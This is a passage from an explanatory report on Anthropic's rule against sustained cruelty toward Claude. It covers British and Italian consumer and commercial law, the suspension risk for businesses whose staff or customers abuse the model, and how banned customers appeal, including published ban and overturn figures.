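Under Anthropic's UK terms, British subscribers lose their right to a refund if they start using Claude within the first 14 days, whereas an Italian subscriber would lose only the share already used. Nearly everyone tries a new subscription straight away, so few British subscribers can get the refund.

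In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 replaces the EU directives. Under section 62, a term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Section 68 requires plain and intelligible language, and section 69 resolves ambiguity in the consumer's favour. Like the EU list, paragraph 7 of Schedule 2 says a term may be unfair if it lets a company end a contract and keep money paid for services it hasn't supplied.

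Section 50 could help a novelist more than anything in EU law. A trader's statement to a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when buying the service or making a later decision about it. A hobby writer who read the October announcement and then began a brutal prison story could argue that Anthropic's promise about dark themes became a term of the contract. The "entire agreement" clause shouldn't defeat this argument, because section 57 limits a company's ability to exclude the right.

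The argument has two weak points. First, a public blog post may not count as something Anthropic told this consumer. Second, section 50 covers services, but a court might classify Claude as digital content, for which the Act has separate rules. In its terms, Anthropic promises satisfactory quality, fitness for purpose and a match with the description, which are the Act's standards for digital content. Either way, a subscriber can claim a price reduction for a defective product, under section 44 if Claude is digital content or section 56 if it is a service.

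Anthropic would probably cite *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) on the refund. A car park operator charged Barry Beavis £85 for overstaying in a free car park by almost an hour. The operator had lost no money, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and the sum wasn't excessive. Anthropic could say it has a similar interest in deterring cruelty to Claude, especially if Claude might be able to suffer.

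But Beavis faced a fixed charge displayed on large, prominent signs. Anthropic's no-refund sentence is far less prominent, and the amount a subscriber loses varies. The Supreme Court also thought a reasonable motorist would have accepted the charge in return for free parking. A subscriber who had paid for a year in advance might accept a ban for cruelty but would probably object to losing the whole balance. *Beavis* makes the British case for a refund less certain than the Italian one, though paragraph 7 still gives the subscriber a good argument.

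In England and Wales, the small claims track normally handles such disputes when the claim is for £10,000 or less, and the court fee for the smallest claims is £35. A subscriber in Scotland or Northern Ireland can use the courts there.

### Regulators and consumer groups

No consumer authority or organization appears to have commented on the anti-cruelty rule. Sky TG24's report cited the BBC and Anthropic but no regulator. No ban under the rule has been publicly reported, so regulators have had little reason to look into it.

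Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law and has examined similar powers. In September 2020, it opened investigations into the cloud-storage services Google Drive, iCloud and Dropbox, questioning clauses that gave the companies broad power to suspend or interrupt the service, excluded liability for lost files, and let them change the contract unilaterally.

Those were suspicions at the start of a case, so they don't establish that a power to suspend is unlawful. An Italian subscriber's lawyer would need to check how the authority ruled on each clause before relying on the case. The services also differ, since losing years of family photographs is usually worse than losing a chatbot. But Claude subscribers increasingly keep long projects in their accounts, and Anthropic claims much the same powers over those accounts.

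Under Article 37-bis of Italy's Consumer Code, the competition authority (AGCM) can investigate a standard term and declare it unfair. Companies can also ask the AGCM in advance whether a term is acceptable, so Anthropic could ask about its no-refund clause before banning anyone in Italy. Consumer organizations can also ask courts to stop companies from using unfair terms.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has also reviewed cloud storage. Its review raised concerns about companies changing or ending services without notice, and in 2016 Dixons Carphone, JustCloud and Livedrive agreed to make their terms fairer. Since April 2025, the authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Both authorities would find the refund clause easier to challenge than the cruelty rule, because the clause applies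 to every subscriber banned for any material breach.

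## When a company's employee or customer abuses Claude

A company that pays for Claude can lose access because of what its employees or customers type. Anthropic's Commercial Terms require a business and "its Users", who include its own customers, to comply with the Usage Policy when they use Claude. The business is also "responsible for all activity under its account", which includes sustained cruelty toward Claude by an employee or by a stranger on the company's website.

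Anthropic's January 2024 terms required a business only to use "reasonable efforts" to make its end users follow the policy. A company that had published clear rules and blocked the worst offenders could argue that it had met this standard. The current terms have no such standard, so a company can take every sensible precaution and still be in breach.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the current terms to 17 June 2025 and had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. The anti-cruelty rule reached businesses through the Usage Policy instead. Changes to the terms, including the policy, take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice, so a business probably can't argue, as a European subscriber might, that it isn't bound by the rule because nobody told it about the change.

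### What Anthropic can do to a business account

| Measure | Grounds | Notice | Chance to fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of all or part of the service | A reasonable belief that the business or any user is breaking the rules | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice, not necessarily in advance | Access resumes after the problem is fixed |
| Termination for breach | A material breach | 30 days, with details of the breach | Yes, within the 30 days |
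| Termination for convenience | None needed | 30 days | No |
| Immediate termination | A reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service | Notice, but no waiting period | No |

Suspension is the main danger for the company because Anthropic can impose it immediately over one user's conduct. The right to fix a breach before termination protects the company less than it seems to. A shop could block every abusive customer within a week and still receive an ordinary 30-day termination notice the next day.

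The Usage Policy lets Anthropic act on suspicion, but the Commercial Terms require a reasonable belief before it suspends an account. The policy is part of the terms, so Anthropic could try to rely on the lower standard. The business has the better argument, since the clause on reasonable belief deals specifically with suspending business accounts and would be pointless if suspicion were enough.

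Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a "Service Suspension", including lost data and profits. But the terms define a Service Suspension as a suspension made on the listed grounds. If Anthropic had no reasonable basis for believing that anyone broke the rules, a business could argue that the suspension doesn't meet the definition, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

Even then, the general limits on liability would exclude the business's lost revenue and the cost of substitute services, and cap everything else at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The limits protect both sides, but they don't apply to the business's duty to defend Anthropic if an outsider sues over a user's violation of the policy. Cruelty toward Claude is unlikely to give an outsider grounds to sue.

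API customers often pay in advance by buying credits. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), credits are non-refundable, can't be transferred to another account, and expire after a year or when the customer closes its account. Anthropic doesn't say what happens to credits if it closes the account, but a business without access can't spend them. If the suspension was wrongful, the business could claim the unused balance as a direct loss. Anthropic also doesn't promise in its Commercial Terms to refund unused fees for Team seats, so a company has a weaker claim to a refund than someone with a $20 Pro subscription.

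Irish law applies to disputes with businesses in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The parties first try to settle for 45 days. If they fail, a single arbitrator in Dublin decides the dispute in English. Businesses elsewhere go to arbitration in San Francisco under California law. Both groups give up class actions. Under the terms, the arbitrator must also treat neither side as the drafter, so a business can't use the usual argument that unclear wording should count against the company that wrote it.

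Few businesses can wait 45 days. The terms let them ask a court for an injunction, an order that could restore access while the dispute continues. The court would consider whether money could make up for the loss later. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a clause limiting damages can help show that money would not be enough. That case concerned a company about to lose its license to market an online trading platform. Irish courts don't have to follow English decisions but often consider them. A large company might seek an injunction, but a small shop would probably spend more on lawyers than it lost.

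### An employee on a Team plan

Suppose a design agency in Turin has 25 people on a Team plan. For six weeks, one of them spends the last half hour of each day telling Claude that it is worthless and deserves to suffer. The employee has broken the anti-cruelty rule, and the agency has broken its contract even if nobody else there knew about it.

The contract allows suspension of "any portion or all" of the service, so Anthropic could block one seat or shut out all 25 people. According to Anthropic's help page about bans, a person's own account can be in good standing while an organization they belong to is "on hold". When they log in, they see which organization Anthropic has paused and can click "Request a review". So 24 innocent colleagues could lose their work accounts but should keep any personal ones.

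The help page doesn't explain when Anthropic would block only the abusive employee. That would be the obvious response to one person's cruelty, and Anthropic has promised to keep the rule for extreme cases, so it seems unlikely to suspend the whole agency. But the contract doesn't require Anthropic to choose the narrowest measure that would work.

The agency can remove the employee's seat before Anthropic acts. If Anthropic has already suspended everyone at the agency, removing the seat is also the best way to get the service back, because Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to restore access once the problem is fixed. But if Anthropic has banned the employee personally, the policy's rule against evading bans bars the agency from giving them a new seat or letting them borrow a colleague's login.

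The agency may be able to read the conversations. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require Team and Enterprise customers to tell their staff that the employer can access and control the data they submit, and that the Usage Policy applies to them. An agency that never told its staff this has broken its contract with Anthropic and made the employee harder to discipline.

Italian employment law makes the same omission more serious. Under Article 4 of the Workers' Statute (Law 300 of 1970), an employer can use information from work tools against an employee only if it has properly explained how the tools work and how it carries out checks, and has complied with privacy law. Article 7 requires the employer to display its disciplinary rules at work and to hear the employee's side before imposing anything harsher than a verbal reprimand. The agency therefore can't use six weeks of chats to dismiss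 an employee for cruelty to Claude unless it has met these requirements.

The Usage Policy treats AI recommendations about disciplining workers as high-risk. If a manager has Claude read the transcripts and recommend a punishment, a qualified person must review the recommendation before the agency acts on it, and the employee has to know that AI was involved.

### Organizations that lost access in 2026

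Anthropic has cut off access for whole organizations before, though not for cruelty. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts after receiving what it called a vague notice about a policy violation. Belo said it could appeal only through a Google Form. It got its accounts back after about 15 hours.

Another company said Anthropic blocked its entire Team plan, including the administrators, but that its API keys kept working and it still received a renewal bill. If so, the people who could normally check usage and spending were locked out while the company's software kept running up charges. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

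Both suspensions came before Anthropic announced the anti-cruelty rule, so they can't show how it will enforce that rule, and two cases are too few to show much about how often companies lose access. But they show that the Turin agency's worst case is possible. A large part of a company can lose Claude at once without a clear explanation, and the company can lose most of a working day to a mistake even if Anthropic corrects it fairly quickly.

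### An Italian shop's support chatbot

Suppose a shop in Verona sells kitchen appliances online and runs its support chatbot on Claude through the API. The chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month. Twelve customers are persistently abusive and have five abusive chats each, for a total of 60, or 0.15 percent of all conversations.

Probably only three of the twelve customers have broken the rule. They open the chat at night only to torment the bot, and their behavior is sustained and has no discernible purpose. The other nine have a broken blender or a missing parcel, and they keep coming back because nobody has solved the problem. They are rude, but their chats have a purpose, and Anthropic has said that ordinary frustration is fine.

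Those three people have no contract with Anthropic, but the shop does, and Anthropic can suspend the shop for the misconduct of "any User". Fifteen chats out of 40,000 hardly look like one of the extreme cases described in Anthropic's announcement, but the terms don't set a minimum amount of misconduct for suspension.

The shop can see who the three are if its software keeps logs and customers sign in before chatting. Anthropic sees requests from the shop's account and may not be able to tell one customer from another, in which case the abuse looks like scattered insults from the shop as a whole. Anthropic's API lets developers attach an anonymous ID for each end user, and Anthropic says it may use these IDs to detect abuse. With the IDs, Anthropic could recognize that three people are responsible, and the shop could find and block those customers.

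Anthropic sees much less if the shop gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that host the models. Anthropic says its technology there doesn't give it access to customers' inputs or outputs, except for "Covered Models", which it designates. Anthropic may keep and review conversations with those models for safety, even if it has promised the customer not to store data. The shop also has to follow the cloud provider's own policies.

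According to Anthropic's help page, warnings to API customers depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". The three night-time visitors' messages can therefore add up with every other violation on the account, including those from another product the shop runs on Claude. The shop could receive a warning even if none of its customers did very much individually.

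Anthropic doesn't publish the thresholds or say whether they are numbers or percentages. If the limit were 50 violations a month, the Verona shop would reach it when one chat in 800 was a violation, while a shop with only 400 chats could have violations in one out of ten and stay below it. A percentage limit would favor the larger shop. These figures are invented, but a company with a busy chatbot can't assume that a low violation rate will keep it below the limit.

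The shop's duties are fairly light. It has to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, warn customers to check the bot's factual claims before relying on them, and answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it uses Claude. Anthropic doesn't expressly require it to monitor chats for cruelty or report abusive customers. But once the shop gets a warning, it has to stop the abuse somehow or risk a suspension.

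If a suspension took the shop's chatbot offline for three days around Black Friday, the shop might miss €20,000 in sales and pay €3,000 for temporary staff. The contract excludes liability for the missed sales as lost revenue, and probably for the staff as the cost of a substitute service. If the shop had paid Anthropic €7,200 over the previous year, it could recover at most that amount for any other losses, most obviously the credits it couldn't use.

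### What Italian coverage says about November

An Italian shop owner who had followed the news would have learned little of this. Sky TG24 said in its headline that it would explain what changes from November, but it addressed users in general and didn't mention paying businesses. It reported that Anthropic had introduced a block on abusive interactions and noted that Claude could already end some conversations. The owner might conclude that Claude will end conversations with abusive customers by itself, but the shop would have to build that feature into its API chatbot.

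Several outlets made the rule sound broader than it is. Zazoom's *Vietato maltrattare l' intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of a piece from Quotidiano Nazionale, refers to a ban on "offensive or degrading" treatment, but neither word is in the rule. The headline of Punto Informatico's *Si può insultare Claude?* goes on to say that the new policy forbids insults, although the summary correctly limits the ban to prolonged verbal abuse.

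RaiNews came closer to the rule by reporting that the ban covers only extreme cases, according to Zazoom's summary, *Anthropic introduce il divieto di abusi prolungati e crudeli* (2026). But the summary, like Sky TG24's article, wrongly places the exceptions in the policy. This error matters more to a company than to an Italian consumer, because the Commercial Terms exclude other understandings between the parties about the service.

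Other Italian writers were more interested in Claude than in its customers. Open used the announcement to discuss whether AI could be conscious, according to Zazoom's *Anthropic vieta i comportamenti abusivi o crudeli verso Claude* (2026). Massimiliano Parente's il Giornale column *Anthropic, vietato insultare Claude, bisogna essere gentili* (2026) is a mock etiquette guide. For example, he suggests praising Claude's optimism about accounting if it turns a loss of three million into a profit. He also calls the change "new conditions of use", but only the Usage Policy changed for businesses.

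Since 12 November, the contract has allowed Anthropic to suspend a company that pays for Claude if the company's staff or customers are cruel to Claude. Anthropic may try to do so on suspicion alone. The clauses on notice, liability, credits and arbitration have not changed. No Italian report appears to explain what the rule means for paying companies.

### Laws that may protect a company

Consumer law mostly doesn't protect companies, and Anthropic's British consumer terms, for example, refer anyone acting for an organization to the Commercial Terms. Italy makes an exception in its rules against unfair commercial practices, which also protect microenterprises, meaning businesses with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or total assets. If the Verona shop is that small, it could complain to the competition authority about misleading or aggressive conduct, but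 it couldn't use the consumer rules on unfair terms.

Under Article 1341 of Italy's Civil Code, certain burdensome clauses in standard terms have no effect unless the other side specifically approves them in writing. These include limits on liability, a right to withdraw from the contract or suspend performance, and arbitration. Anthropic's terms contain all of these. Article 1342 extends the requirement to contracts made on standard forms. Italian businesses usually satisfy it with a second signature below a list of the burdensome clauses.

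Italian judges have disagreed about what counts as a signature online. In 2012, a court in Catanzaro considered eBay's suspension of a seller's account and held that a click wasn't enough to approve clauses of this kind. Other courts have accepted a separate tick box. If Italian law applied, a shop that ticked only one box for Anthropic's entire contract would have a good argument under either approach.

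But the contract specifies Irish law. Under Article 3 of the EU's Rome I Regulation, businesses can generally choose the law that governs their contract. Italy's mandatory rules would override that choice if everything else about the deal were Italian, but Anthropic's contracting company is in Ireland, so an arbitrator in Dublin would probably not apply Articles 1341 and 1342.

The choice of Irish law also weakens an argument based on good faith. Article 1375 of the Italian code requires both sides to perform a contract in good faith. In a 2009 case about Renault dealers, Italy's highest court held that judges can review whether a company abused its right to end a contract, even when the contract doesn't restrict that right. Ireland has no equivalent general duty, as its Court of Appeal confirmed in *Flynn v Breccia* (2017). A business would therefore have to rely on the specific promises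 in Anthropic's terms, such as the requirement of a reasonable belief.

Italy also prohibits the abuse of economic dependence, which Article 9 of Law 192 of 1998 defines as a situation where one company can impose an excessive imbalance of rights and duties on a business partner. The abuses it lists include arbitrarily interrupting an existing commercial relationship. The law was written for subcontractors, but Italy's highest court has applied it more widely. Judges consider whether the weaker company has satisfactory alternatives, and the Verona shop could switch to a chatbot from OpenAI or Google.

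Since 2022, the law has presumed dependence when a company uses a digital platform's intermediation services and the platform plays a decisive role in reaching customers or suppliers. That fits a marketplace such as Amazon much better than Claude, which answers the shop's customers but doesn't bring them in. The claim would be stronger for a software company that had built its whole product around Claude and needed months to replace it. Even that company would first have to persuade a court to apply Italian law and hear the case despite the contract.

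The EU's Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854) avoids the problem of Irish law because it applies in Ireland too. Under Article 13, an unfair term that one company imposes on another isn't binding. The article protects businesses of every size, but it covers only terms about data access, data use, and liability or remedies connected with data obligations, so it probably doesn't cover the shop's right to keep getting answers from Claude.

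Article 13 of the EU Data Act could help the Turin agency recover its work. It presumes a term unfair if the term stops a company, during the contract or for a reasonable time afterward, from getting a copy of data the company provided or generated. The agency could use this if Anthropic relied on its terms to withhold six months of project chats. Article 13 applies to contracts made after 12 September 2025. From September 2027 it will also cover older contracts with no fixed end date, including those on Anthropic's standard terms.

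A term counts as imposed only if the weaker company tried to negotiate it and couldn't influence it. A shop that clicked "accept" without asking for a change may therefore get no protection. It meets the condition if it emailed Anthropic to request a change before accepting and was refused or ignored.

### What a business can do

A company should start by writing its own rules. The Verona shop could put a line in the chat window saying it may close abusive conversations, with a link to a short explanation. The Turin agency needs a staff policy that mentions the anti-cruelty rule, explains that managers may read chats, and fits its disciplinary code. These rules make it easier to block the person responsible, but the company is still liable to Anthropic.

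The shop can also stop most abuse before it accumulates. Its software could warn a customer after several abusive messages, close the chat if the abuse continues, and block the customer from the bot after a few closed chats. The limit should be high enough that someone who swears once about a missing parcel still gets help. A blocked customer may still have a valid claim for a faulty appliance, so the shop has to offer an email address or a phone number. The software shouldn't cut off a person who might be in danger, since Anthropic tells Claude to keep talking in that situation.

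A shop that uses Claude to find abusive customers could break the Usage Policy if it chooses the wrong method. The policy forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and using the models to score people on their social behavior without telling them or getting their consent. A filter that looks for threats and repeated insults in the text should be fine. A hidden "anger score" for each customer could break a rule that protects people, which would be worse than the abuse of Claude.

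Sending an anonymous ID with each request helps separate one bad customer from the rest. Separate API keys for each product make it easier to find the source of a problem, although Anthropic's warnings still cover the whole account. Opening a second account to keep the chatbot's violations away from other products is risky, because the policy forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection. A company with a good reason for two accounts should ask Anthropic first.

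Large customers can try to negotiate. Changes to the standard terms need both sides' signatures, and Anthropic has adapted its terms for US government bodies that buy through Carahsoft. The most useful changes would be:

- 48 hours' notice before a suspension over an end user's conduct
- a suspension limited to the seat or API key involved
- a named person to contact in an emergency
- a refund of unused credits if Anthropic ends the contract

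A small shop will probably get none of these. Suspension clauses are common, and ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* counts similar ones on 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks. That count is generous, since one of its examples is only a right to cancel a membership with reasonable notice. But a competitor's standard terms may well be no better. The shop should still send the email, because a refusal would help the shop under the Data Act.

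Limiting the damage in advance is cheaper. A business can buy credits in small amounts. If its account is suspended and it can still log in, it can turn off automatic top-ups. It should keep its customer records, chatbot instructions and finished work outside Claude, and set up bank or card alerts for new charges in case its administrators lose access.

A second supplier is the best protection for a chatbot that customers depend on. The shop could prepare a backup that runs on another company's model, test it every month and switch to it within an hour. The backup has to be a different model because, if Anthropic bans the shop, using Claude through Amazon or Google may evade the ban.

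## How a banned customer can appeal and how often appeals succeed

A customer who thinks Anthropic was wrong to close their account can appeal. About one appeal in ten succeeded in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't promise to explain the ban, show its evidence or decide the appeal by a particular date, though customers in Europe may have a legal right to more than Anthropic offers.

### From the warning to the final answer

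Some customers get a warning before a ban. On its help page about bans, Anthropic writes that it warns users if it believes their prompts violate the Usage Policy, and that anyone who disagrees can email the company. A mistaken warning is worth contesting. Anthropic lists "repeated violations" of the policy among its reasons for bans, so an uncontested warning could make a later one look like part of a pattern. But the policy also lets Anthropic ban people without warning, and several banned users say they received none.

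The ban notice may explain very little. *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, quotes a notice that a user in Georgia posted online. In it, Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" that violated the Usage Policy, and that the user had lost access after staff reviewed them. The notice named no rule, date or conversation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently verified the message, but No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign against unexplained bans, describes a very similar notice to another customer.

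To appeal, the customer goes to claude.ai, logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. The form opens only for people who are logged in, so a banned customer will need the email address they signed up with. In September 2025 it was a Google form titled *Account Ban Appeal*, for people who believed Anthropic's systems had wrongly disabled their account.

Anthropic's Safeguards Team reviews appeals. The same team designs the monitoring that leads to bans, so the review isn't independent, although a different employee may handle it. Anthropic writes only that the team "can further investigate" and doesn't promise that a person will read every appeal. According to Tech Times UK, if the customer has been through an identity check, Anthropic can also consult the records held by Persona, the company that runs those checks. Those records could settle a dispute about someone's identity but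 wouldn't help much with an accusation of cruelty.

Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals. In a notice on its help page, it attributes slow replies to a recent launch and a rise in email. The 2025 form had almost the same notice, so delays may be normal. Amir6, a user banned in June, wrote in *None-US Claude users* that Anthropic estimated a wait of about ten business days. The customer in No AI Lockout's account waited three to four weeks and sent several follow-up emails without hearing from a human. The Argentine company Belo got its accounts back in about 15 hours.

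Anthropic can reject an appeal with as little explanation as it gave in the original notice. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, describes a paying Max subscriber whose account Anthropic disabled on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the subscriber's appeal, citing a violation of the Usage Policy but no specific clause. When the subscriber tried again, Anthropic replied that the decision was final. According to the article, flagged users then find no form on the appeal page, only a notice that their account will remain closed.

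### What the customer can see and answer

Suppose the novelist in Oregon receives a notice like the one from Georgia. They know they wrote a violent prison drama, but they don't know whether Anthropic thinks they were cruel to Claude or objects to something else, such as a sexual scene, a borrowed login or a suspicious-looking payment card. A careful appeal about the novel might answer an accusation Anthropic never made. The novelist should ask which rule they broke and explain the book anyway.

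Because the notices are vague, a person banned for cruelty may not know that this was the reason. The lack of reported bans is therefore only weak evidence that such bans are rare.

Anthropic doesn't describe any way for a customer to see the flagged messages or the "signals". There is a decent reason for this in cases of fraud or hacking, where details could help the person avoid detection next time. That reason hardly applies to cruelty, because telling customers which of their chats Anthropic considered cruel would reveal very little about its security.

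The customer may be able to get a copy of their own data to use as evidence. According to the help page, all banned users can log in and export their data without contacting Anthropic, but the company may restrict what they get depending on the violation. A novelist whose chats contain nothing dangerous should have a good case for a full copy.

Banned users report mixed results when they try to export their chats. One person in Meduza's article could still export his after a ban, although his appeal failed. Amir6 received a file of about 235 bytes containing a name, phone number and time zone but no conversations. No AI Lockout says its customer had no way to view or export old chats. These last two complaints appear to be older than the Meduza case, so the export may have improved. Banned users can also delete their accounts from the same screen as the appeal form, but this is risky for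 anyone who wants to appeal because it could destroy their best evidence.

### The figures

The figures below come from Anthropic's February 2025 report and its updates in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturns per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
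| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Appeals rose by about the same factor, but successful appeals rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain either increase in its report. More users would mean more bans, but user growth alone wouldn't make appeals three times as likely to succeed. The figures are consistent with new automated checks catching more innocent people, or with Anthropic's reviewers becoming more willing to admit mistakes.

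新智元 suggests that many of the bans could involve accounts that black-market sellers create in bulk or people in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It also mentions someone who lost an account 15 minutes after signing up, before sending any messages. If many bans are like that one, we can learn little from the total about how Anthropic treats people because of their conversations.

Anthropic's expansion of enforcement in August and September 2026 can't explain the jump, because it came later. Anthropic told investors about the expansion in a securities filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). In the same filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year, before it limited or ended their access. Some of the people losing access therefore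 spend a lot of money, but the published ban totals don't separate paying customers from free users.

Anthropic's published figures don't separate bans by reason, and they all predate the anti-cruelty rule. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, it will publish figures for the second half of 2026 early next year. The rule was in force for only 50 days of that period, and a handful of cruelty bans would not be noticeable in a total of millions.

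The overturn rate also doesn't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake, since a low rate could come from accurate bans or from careless reviews. The Anthropic Verdict, a website critical of the company, calculates that Anthropic never restored 99.88 percent of the accounts it banned in late 2025. The arithmetic is right, but at least 96 percent of those bans were never appealed, and many of the account owners may have known why they were banned. 新智元 also goes too far when it treats the low success rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than miss one guilty one.

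The 42,000 overturns in early 2026 equal 0.4 percent of all bans in that period. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million bans would be mistakes. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than sellers of fake accounts. But 0.4 percent could be too low, since some innocent people don't appeal and others may lose appeals they should have won. A sound estimate would require rechecking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

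The ratios are also imprecise for smaller reasons: some overturns probably concern bans from the previous six months, one person can lose several accounts, and the total may count repeated appeals separately. A banned customer can reasonably conclude from the figures that appeals sometimes succeed, but not that their own chance is one in ten.

### Why cruelty is harder to review

A ban for an unsupported location usually depends on where the customer lives. The customer can send a lease or a utility bill, and a reviewer can compare it with the account's internet address and payment card. These cases can still be difficult. Meduza describes a paying subscriber with Russian citizenship who lives in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and who lost his account right after uploading his passport. Anthropic's policy lists supported countries and regions and doesn't mention citizenship. Nobody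 outside the company knows whether the passport caused the ban, but documents could at least show where he lives.

A reviewer has to read the conversations to decide whether someone was needlessly cruel to Claude, because no document shows it. If the user wrote 40 messages an evening for a month, the reviewer has 1,200 messages to read, plus Claude's replies. The reviewer then has to decide whether the behavior was sustained, how bad it was, and whether it had a purpose. If the novelist first mentions the prison drama in the appeal, Anthropic could answer that the purpose wasn't "discernible", the word in the announcement that CBS News quoted.

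That would be harsh, and a fair reviewer should consider the explanation. But the Ohio subscriber, who did torment Claude, could also claim to be writing a novel. A lack of emails to an editor would prove little, because many amateur writers never show their work to anyone. Two conscientious reviewers could read the same month of chats and disagree.

The workload makes this worse, because Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. A reviewer may be able to check an address in ten minutes, but can't read a month of role-play in that time. Anthropic can review cruelty bans carefully only if it issues few of them, as it says it intends to, or hires many more reviewers.

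Anthropic explains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that it detects violations with classifiers, which are Claude models instructed or trained to recognize particular kinds of misuse. It hasn't announced a classifier for cruelty, but if it uses one, a Claude model will help decide whether a person has abused Claude. Even without bias, the model might mistake dark fiction for abuse, which is a good reason to have a human read the chats on appeal.

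### What banned customers complain about

The complaints come mostly from users' posts, which are often anonymous and mostly unverified. People whose appeals succeeded have less reason to post, so the posts can't be used to tell how appeals usually turn out. None of the complaints is known to involve the anti-cruelty rule.

Banned customers often complain about payments. The New Zealand subscriber said Anthropic had charged him two days before the ban. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that several people on the $200 Max plan had lost their accounts without warning, one of them just after renewing for 12 months. That user said they had only built a Mac app to track their usage. AnthropicWHAT's *Users report Claude account suspensions after payment* collects claims that Anthropic bans people shortly after they subscribe and charges them anyway, and that its support bot won't put them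 through to a human. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a company's account of its own suspension, says the company received a renewal bill while suspended and heard nothing after contacting Anthropic through several channels.

A charge two days before a ban may just be bad timing, although the customer can still ask for the unused part of the fee. A new charge after a permanent ban would be much harder to defend, because Anthropic would be billing for a service it had refused to provide. Amir6 fared better. Anthropic refunded both the monthly membership and some credits, even though it had accused Amir6 in its notice of breaking the rules on supported countries. If that account is accurate, Anthropic sometimes refunds more than its contract requires, so it makes sense to ask.

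Two campaigns want Anthropic to change how it handles bans and appeals. In *Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, gck1 describes a petition asking the company to review bans manually, offer fair appeals and restore legitimate accounts. The other campaign, No AI Lockout, began after a student's father lost a paid Max account. It asks all AI companies for clear reasons, human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data and a way to get an account back. It says it doesn't want companies to drop their safety rules.

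Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered either campaign, and it hadn't commented on the passport complaints when Meduza published its article. It could easily meet some of the demands. Naming the rule in each ban notice would take one sentence, and Anthropic presumably knows which rule it is enforcing. Having a person review every appeal would take far more work, especially if most appeals come from people who run fake accounts.

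### What the Digital Services Act may require

The EU's Digital Services Act already gives users of some online services much of what campaigners want. Three of its articles matter most to a banned customer.

Under Article 17, a company that stores information for its users must give a clear and specific statement of reasons if it closes someone's account because of information they provided. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the contract term it applied, whether it used automation, and how the person can challenge the decision, so citing only the Usage Policy wouldn't be enough.

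Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months. The platform must handle complaints carefully and can't leave the decision to automated systems alone. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by an EU country, usually at little or no cost, but the body's decision isn't binding.

These rules are familiar on social media. On its *Digital Services Act* page, X tells users they can appeal a suspension internally, through a certified outside body, or both. Dawn reported that one such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, had complained about poor cooperation from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

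In the February 2026 overview of its transparency report, Anthropic accepted that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act's scope but wrote that others don't. It didn't list the covered aspects, but web search is probably one, because Anthropic reported on blocking illegal web addresses through its outside search provider. The report doesn't cover the API or Claude Code as separate services.

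The European Consumer Terms fit this narrow view. If Anthropic takes down third-party content, it promises to make reasonable efforts to tell the person who posted or owns it why, and that person can appeal by replying to the notice. For a closed account, the terms only refer customers to the support center. Anthropic's help page about the act gives EU users a chat tool as their point of contact but describes no special complaint procedure or outside body. The page also says Anthropic's EU audience is well below 45 million a month, which exempts the company from the extra duties of the largest platforms but not from Articles 17, 20 and 21 where they otherwise apply.

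The subscriber in Bologna could argue that Article 17 covers her because Anthropic stores what she types and closed her account over it. Anthropic would say that it sells answers from an AI model and that storing the chats is incidental. Her argument is reasonable, since people use Claude to keep long projects, but no court is known to have decided the point.

Articles 20 and 21 would help her less because they cover platforms that spread users' information to the public, and nobody else sees her private chats. Even if the ability to share chats by link made part of Claude.ai a platform, her ban would concern messages she never shared. She can complain to Italy's regulator for the act, AGCOM, which can pass the case to its counterpart in Ireland, where Anthropic's European company is based.

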